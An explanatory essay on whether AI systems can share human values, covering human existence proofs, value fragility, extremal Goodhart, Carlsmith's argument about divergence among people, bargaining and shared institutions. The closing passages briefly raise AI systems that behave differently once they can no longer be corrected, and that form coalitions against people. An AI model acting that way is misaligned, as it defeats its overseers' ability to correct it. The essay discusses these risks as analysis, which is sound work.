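An *existence proof* needs only one good case, because one exception refutes a claim about all minds, however many minds are possible. Autistic people with ordinary concern for others show that a mind can value people's welfare without reading them well. Psychopathic people show that a mind can reason much as others do without sharing their concern.

These conclusions hold despite the objections, but they apply only to the differences that people have. No human case shows that a mind without a body, a childhood or an inherited reward system can care about anyone, or how to build one that does.

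Rates found in humans do not carry over to AI. If one person in a hundred had very little concern for others, it would be a mistake to give the next AI system a 1 per cent chance of turning out that way, because the figure for people depends on human genes and upbringing. The correlations between thinking style and moral concerns have the same limitation. There are billions of people, but they are all variations on one design, so even someone who knows a great deal about them may be unable to predict how a mind of another design would turn out.

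Rates found in humans may carry over a little better to language models, because these models are trained on human writing. But a researcher who wants to know how often a model lies can test the model, and the result will be far more useful than data on how often people lie.

A *mechanism* can carry over if the AI has the parts the mechanism needs. Byrnes distinguishes an easy argument for trusting an AI from a hard one. The easy argument is that the AI is within the human range in every respect, so whatever is true of people will be true of it. This fails for any AI likely to exist, because even a close copy of a brain might have ten times as many neurons as a human or grow up without other children. The hard argument requires working out how innate drives and experience combine to produce concern for others, then showing that the AI's own will do the same.

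Nobody understands the mechanism behind human concern for others well enough yet to argue from it to conclusions about AI. Research on people suggests some possible mechanisms. Blair's theory, for example, is that children learn not to hurt others because they find a victim's distress unpleasant. If concern for others can come from only one disposition, an AI would need some version of it, but if it can develop in several ways, an AI might not need the one Blair describes. The studies of early frontal injuries fit his theory, but they show at most what a human brain needs in order to develop concern for others.

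Researchers could learn more by building the proposed mechanism into some copies of a simple AI system and leaving it out of others. If only the copies with the mechanism protected others when doing so put them at a disadvantage, in situations unlike their training, the mechanism would probably work outside the human brain. If both groups did, the mechanism would be unnecessary for that kind of system, even if people depend on it.

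## How closely values must match

Even if developers could make an AI system care about people, they would still need to know how closely its values had to match ours. That depends on what the system can do and who can stop it. A neighbour only has to keep the noise down and not steal from you. A trading partner has to want something you have and keep to the contract. A ruler with unlimited power needs to share far more of your values, because nobody can stop the ruler from destroying things that matter only to other people.

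Incentives can make up for large differences in values. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that even particularly evil people mostly don't do anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. Grace expects incentives to work for a narrower range of values when agents are more capable, as with advanced AI systems.

### Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile

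In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that the long-run future will contain almost nothing of worth unless detailed human values shape it, and that losing just one part of those values could be enough to cause this. A mind with all our values except our dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of having helped a friend, but not actually helping, might give itself the feeling. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

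Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent mind would find endless repetition pointless only if it already disliked repetition. Almost any agent benefits from trying new things for a while, but most would then stick with the best thing they had found. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of how humans evolved.

Grace objects that these examples are not small differences, because each removes a whole component of human values. The same reasoning would imply that human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face, yet image generators that have learned from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Children make that sort of mistake when drawing from memory, and people make it when they try to write down human values from memory and leave out boredom. A system that learned from plenty of data might instead value satisfaction slightly too much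 relative to joy. Grace doesn't know of any slight difference of this kind that would be catastrophic.

This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's examples. But emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave worse in general, shows that the differences training produces won't necessarily be small.

Fragility also depends on how the parts of a good future combine. *No easy eutopia* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, treats the value of the future as the product of many factors. With ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1, a future that scores 0.9 on all ten achieves only 35 per cent of the possible value (0.9¹⁰), and one that scores 1 on nine factors and 0.05 on the other achieves 5 per cent. If the scores were averaged instead, both futures would achieve about 90 per cent. The essay argues that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning they count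 few possible futures as close to the best. But a future that achieves a low percentage needn't be bleak. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* suggests that even our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

### A worked example

Suppose a friend is choosing one of 1,000 care homes for your father. You each score every home by your own values. Both sets of scores follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at 0.9. Your friend picks the home they scored highest.

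The highest of 1,000 scores from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. For any given home, your expected score is 0.9 times your friend's, so for the chosen home it is:

0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92

The home chosen for you has an expected score of 2.92 by your values, a tenth less than the 3.24 you would expect if you had chosen for yourself. Only about two homes in 1,000 would score higher than 2.92. If the correlation between your scores and the chooser's were only 0.3, the expected score would be 0.97, which is still better than about five-sixths of the homes.

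Searching more options does not by itself make this worse. On average, the best of a million options scores 4.86 and your friend's choice scores 4.38, still nine-tenths as much. Extreme optimisation becomes ruinous only if the correlation no longer holds.

It might fail if your friend judged homes by how calm the residents were. In ordinary homes, calm residents are mostly contented. But if the options include homes that keep everyone heavily sedated, the calmest home is probably one of those. If your friend's top choice is an unfamiliar home like this, and your scores and your friend's are uncorrelated among such homes, you should expect the choice to be only average for that group by your scores, however highly your friend rates it. For sedated homes, that average is probably terrible.

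The result also depends on how often the top choice is unfamiliar. Suppose there are 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar homes, and your friend's scores have the same average and spread in both groups. Your friend would pick from each group half the time, and you would expect a score of about 1.5. If your friend's scores varied much more among the unfamiliar homes, the top choice would nearly always be unfamiliar, and you would expect a score of about 0. Telling your friend to consider only familiar homes would bring the expected score back to 2.92, but you would miss any unfamiliar home that was better.

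Researchers call this kind of breakdown *extremal Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. It seems to be the best general argument for fragility, but it doesn't show how much two sets of values must differ before they stop correlating, or among which options this happens.

Moral systems may also agree on familiar cases and diverge on extreme ones. Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, suggests that this agreement exists because people developed all the systems from those same familiar cases. Nearly every system approves of giving to charity and condemns stealing from the poor. Taken to extremes, though, utilitarianism might call for filling the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality for spending all our time singing praises inside giant jewelled cubes. Alexander compares this to train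 lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a route as far as West Oakland and then go in very different directions.

The disagreement may be even worse than a correlation of zero. A person with the world's strongest arms usually has a good grip too, but as Alexander notes, a religious believer would find a universe of blissful nervous tissue abominable, not just second best.

### Carlsmith's argument about people

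If small differences in values are so dangerous, other people should be dangerous too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this argument in *An even deeper atheism* (January 2024). It goes roughly like this:

1. Extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values produces an almost worthless future.
2. Anyone who gained enough power would optimise the universe for their own values.
3. People's values differ at least slightly, even after careful reflection.
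4. So if anyone else gained that much power, the future would be almost worthless by your values.

The standard example of a dangerous AI is one that turns everything into paperclips. If Carlsmith's argument is sound, most people are like that AI in relation to one another. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in a machine that supplies perfect experiences, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of ruined futures. Classical utilitarians want happiness as well as an end to suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about ending suffering. The two groups may think alike and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. On the same argument, you could not trust your future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change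 your values slightly.

Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would produce a future far better than paperclips. The argument is a useful test of the fragility claim, because anyone who would trust a kind stranger with the future has to reject one of the premises. They might argue that small differences do little harm, that people would agree after enough reflection, or that nobody would optimise that hard.

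If small differences between people do little harm, similar differences between people and AI may do little harm too. Grace points out that human values are a region of possible values rather than a single point. Even one person might end up in different parts of that region, depending on how they happened to reflect. If an AI with values inside the region decided the future, the result would on average be no worse for you than if some other person decided it.

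That reply seems right, but it does not show that AI systems will fall inside the region, since they may lack something that all people share.

The argument also implies a danger from people who control AI. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With much more power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient pleasure-producing systems, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might see the other's future as a catastrophe, even if the AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

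### Whether people would converge on reflection

People's values vary widely within every country, but they might vary less if everyone had time to think. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill consider the case for this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). People with very different outlooks agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. Many moral disputes are really about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, and help people reflect far more than they can now.

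Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would be enough. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so the fact that people agree in wanting them is weak evidence that they want them for the same purposes. People also have reasons to conform. For example, the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Finally, people have done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could move much further apart as they do more, just as two people who set off from the same spot in any direction will still be close together after 10 metres but could be very far apart after 100 miles.

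The essay also treats past moral progress as weak evidence. Many societies have moved towards liberal values, but those values may have spread because of who won certain wars, or because they suit industrial economies. People with modern values would also naturally think that values have improved. Some past progress came from mistreated groups campaigning for themselves, which animals such as chickens can't do.

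The walking analogy assumes that people wander independently. If they were all heading for the same hill, they would end up together however far they had to walk. Moral realists think moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes are something like that hill. Moorhouse and MacAskill think agreement would be more likely if realism were true, but that people might find the truth so strange that they would ignore it or avoid learning it. Some people already avoid hearing about their obligation to give to charity.

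Moral antirealists think there are no moral truths independent of people's attitudes, so people would need to reach the same values from their own starting points. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They would also have to decide how to reflect, for example whether to trust a strong intuition or a simple theory that contradicts it.

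These are good reasons to doubt that everyone would agree completely, and Moorhouse and MacAskill are asking about something close to complete agreement. Their standard is a future that achieves most of its possible value. People might never agree on the ideal use of distant galaxies but still converge on not torturing anyone. Nobody has observed the kind of reflection their essay describes, so confident predictions either way would be premature.

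### Bargaining

People who never agree may still give each other most of what they want. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, one group might fill our galaxy with a pleasant, ordinary human society while another uses the remaining galaxies to create as much happiness as possible. Both groups might get nearly everything they wanted.

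Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, a later essay, uses a simple model to ask how many people should hold power. Most powerful people in the model are content with resources close to home. A few, the "bodhisattvas", want to fill distant space with flourishing beings, which the model treats as the correct aim. A few "rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one in 10,000 of the N people with power, the expected share of possible value is:

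½ × (1 − 0.9998ᴺ)

The part in brackets is the chance of at least one bodhisattva or rival. It is halved because the two groups are equally common and split the distant resources. With 100 people in power, the expected share is 1 per cent. With 10,000 it is 43 per cent, and with a million it is 50 per cent.

Large groups can also fund things that everyone values a little. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on a common project as much as a cent spent on their own project. No individual would pay for the common project alone. But if N people each agree to pay a dollar, each gains N cents' worth of value, so the deal benefits everyone if N is more than 100.

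But a larger group is more likely to include someone who wants to destroy everything. Weighing these effects, the essay suggests that the best number of people in power is between 10,000 and a million, though it acknowledges that the figures depend on guesses and that the true number is probably higher. The model also assumes that those in power differ as much as people picked at random. A small group that seized power together would probably be much more alike, so the benefits of bargaining would be smaller.

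### Shared institutions and what they assume

People with different values already live together without negotiating about everything. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend most of their money on paperclips. Their neighbours collect stamps or listen to noise music. Nobody needs to stop anyone else, because they all follow rules about violence, property and consent. An AI system that reliably followed such rules could want some very odd things without being a threat.

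If the sect grew rich by honest means and eventually used nearly all the resources within reach to make paperclips, Carlsmith would still consider it a catastrophic waste. But such waste is a different kind of problem from murder or theft, and it doesn't justify the same response.

These arrangements depend on several conditions:

- **Rough equality of power.** Even the strongest person has to sleep and can't fight a whole town. Laws restrain powerful people only while others can enforce them.
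- **Something to offer.** Yudkowsky expects advanced AI systems to be so capable that people would have nothing to trade. Several AI systems might then make peace with one another and leave people out.
- **Agreements that hold.** Each side needs some assurance that the other will keep its word. Someone able to destroy everything could also use threats to extract concessions.
- **Limited interest in other people's business.** A boundary can't satisfy someone who objects to whatever their neighbours do at home. Even tolerant societies make exceptions, such as for child abuse.

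One reader of Carlsmith's earlier essay objected that if adding powerful agents with different values were always bad for you, population growth would be bad for you too. Each new person reduces your share of power, yet a world of 8 billion people seems no worse than a world of 800 million. This is a good reply to the idea that different values are dangerous in themselves. But new people arrive as babies, grow up in existing institutions and end up about as capable as everyone else. The reader accepts that AI systems could be dangerous if they were warlike, stayed outside human culture or formed a coalition against people.

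In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts that an AI with long-term aims and unlimited power would need almost exactly the right values, and that current methods can't reliably produce them. Developers could avoid having to meet this standard by aiming for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. It could refuse for strange reasons and not share anyone's vision of an ideal future, as long as it refused reliably in the dangerous situations it actually met.

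Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares expect this approach to fail too. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, is more hopeful, but thinks that relying on strange motives to restrain AI systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. Developers can test a system's refusals only while they can correct it, and it might behave differently once they can't.
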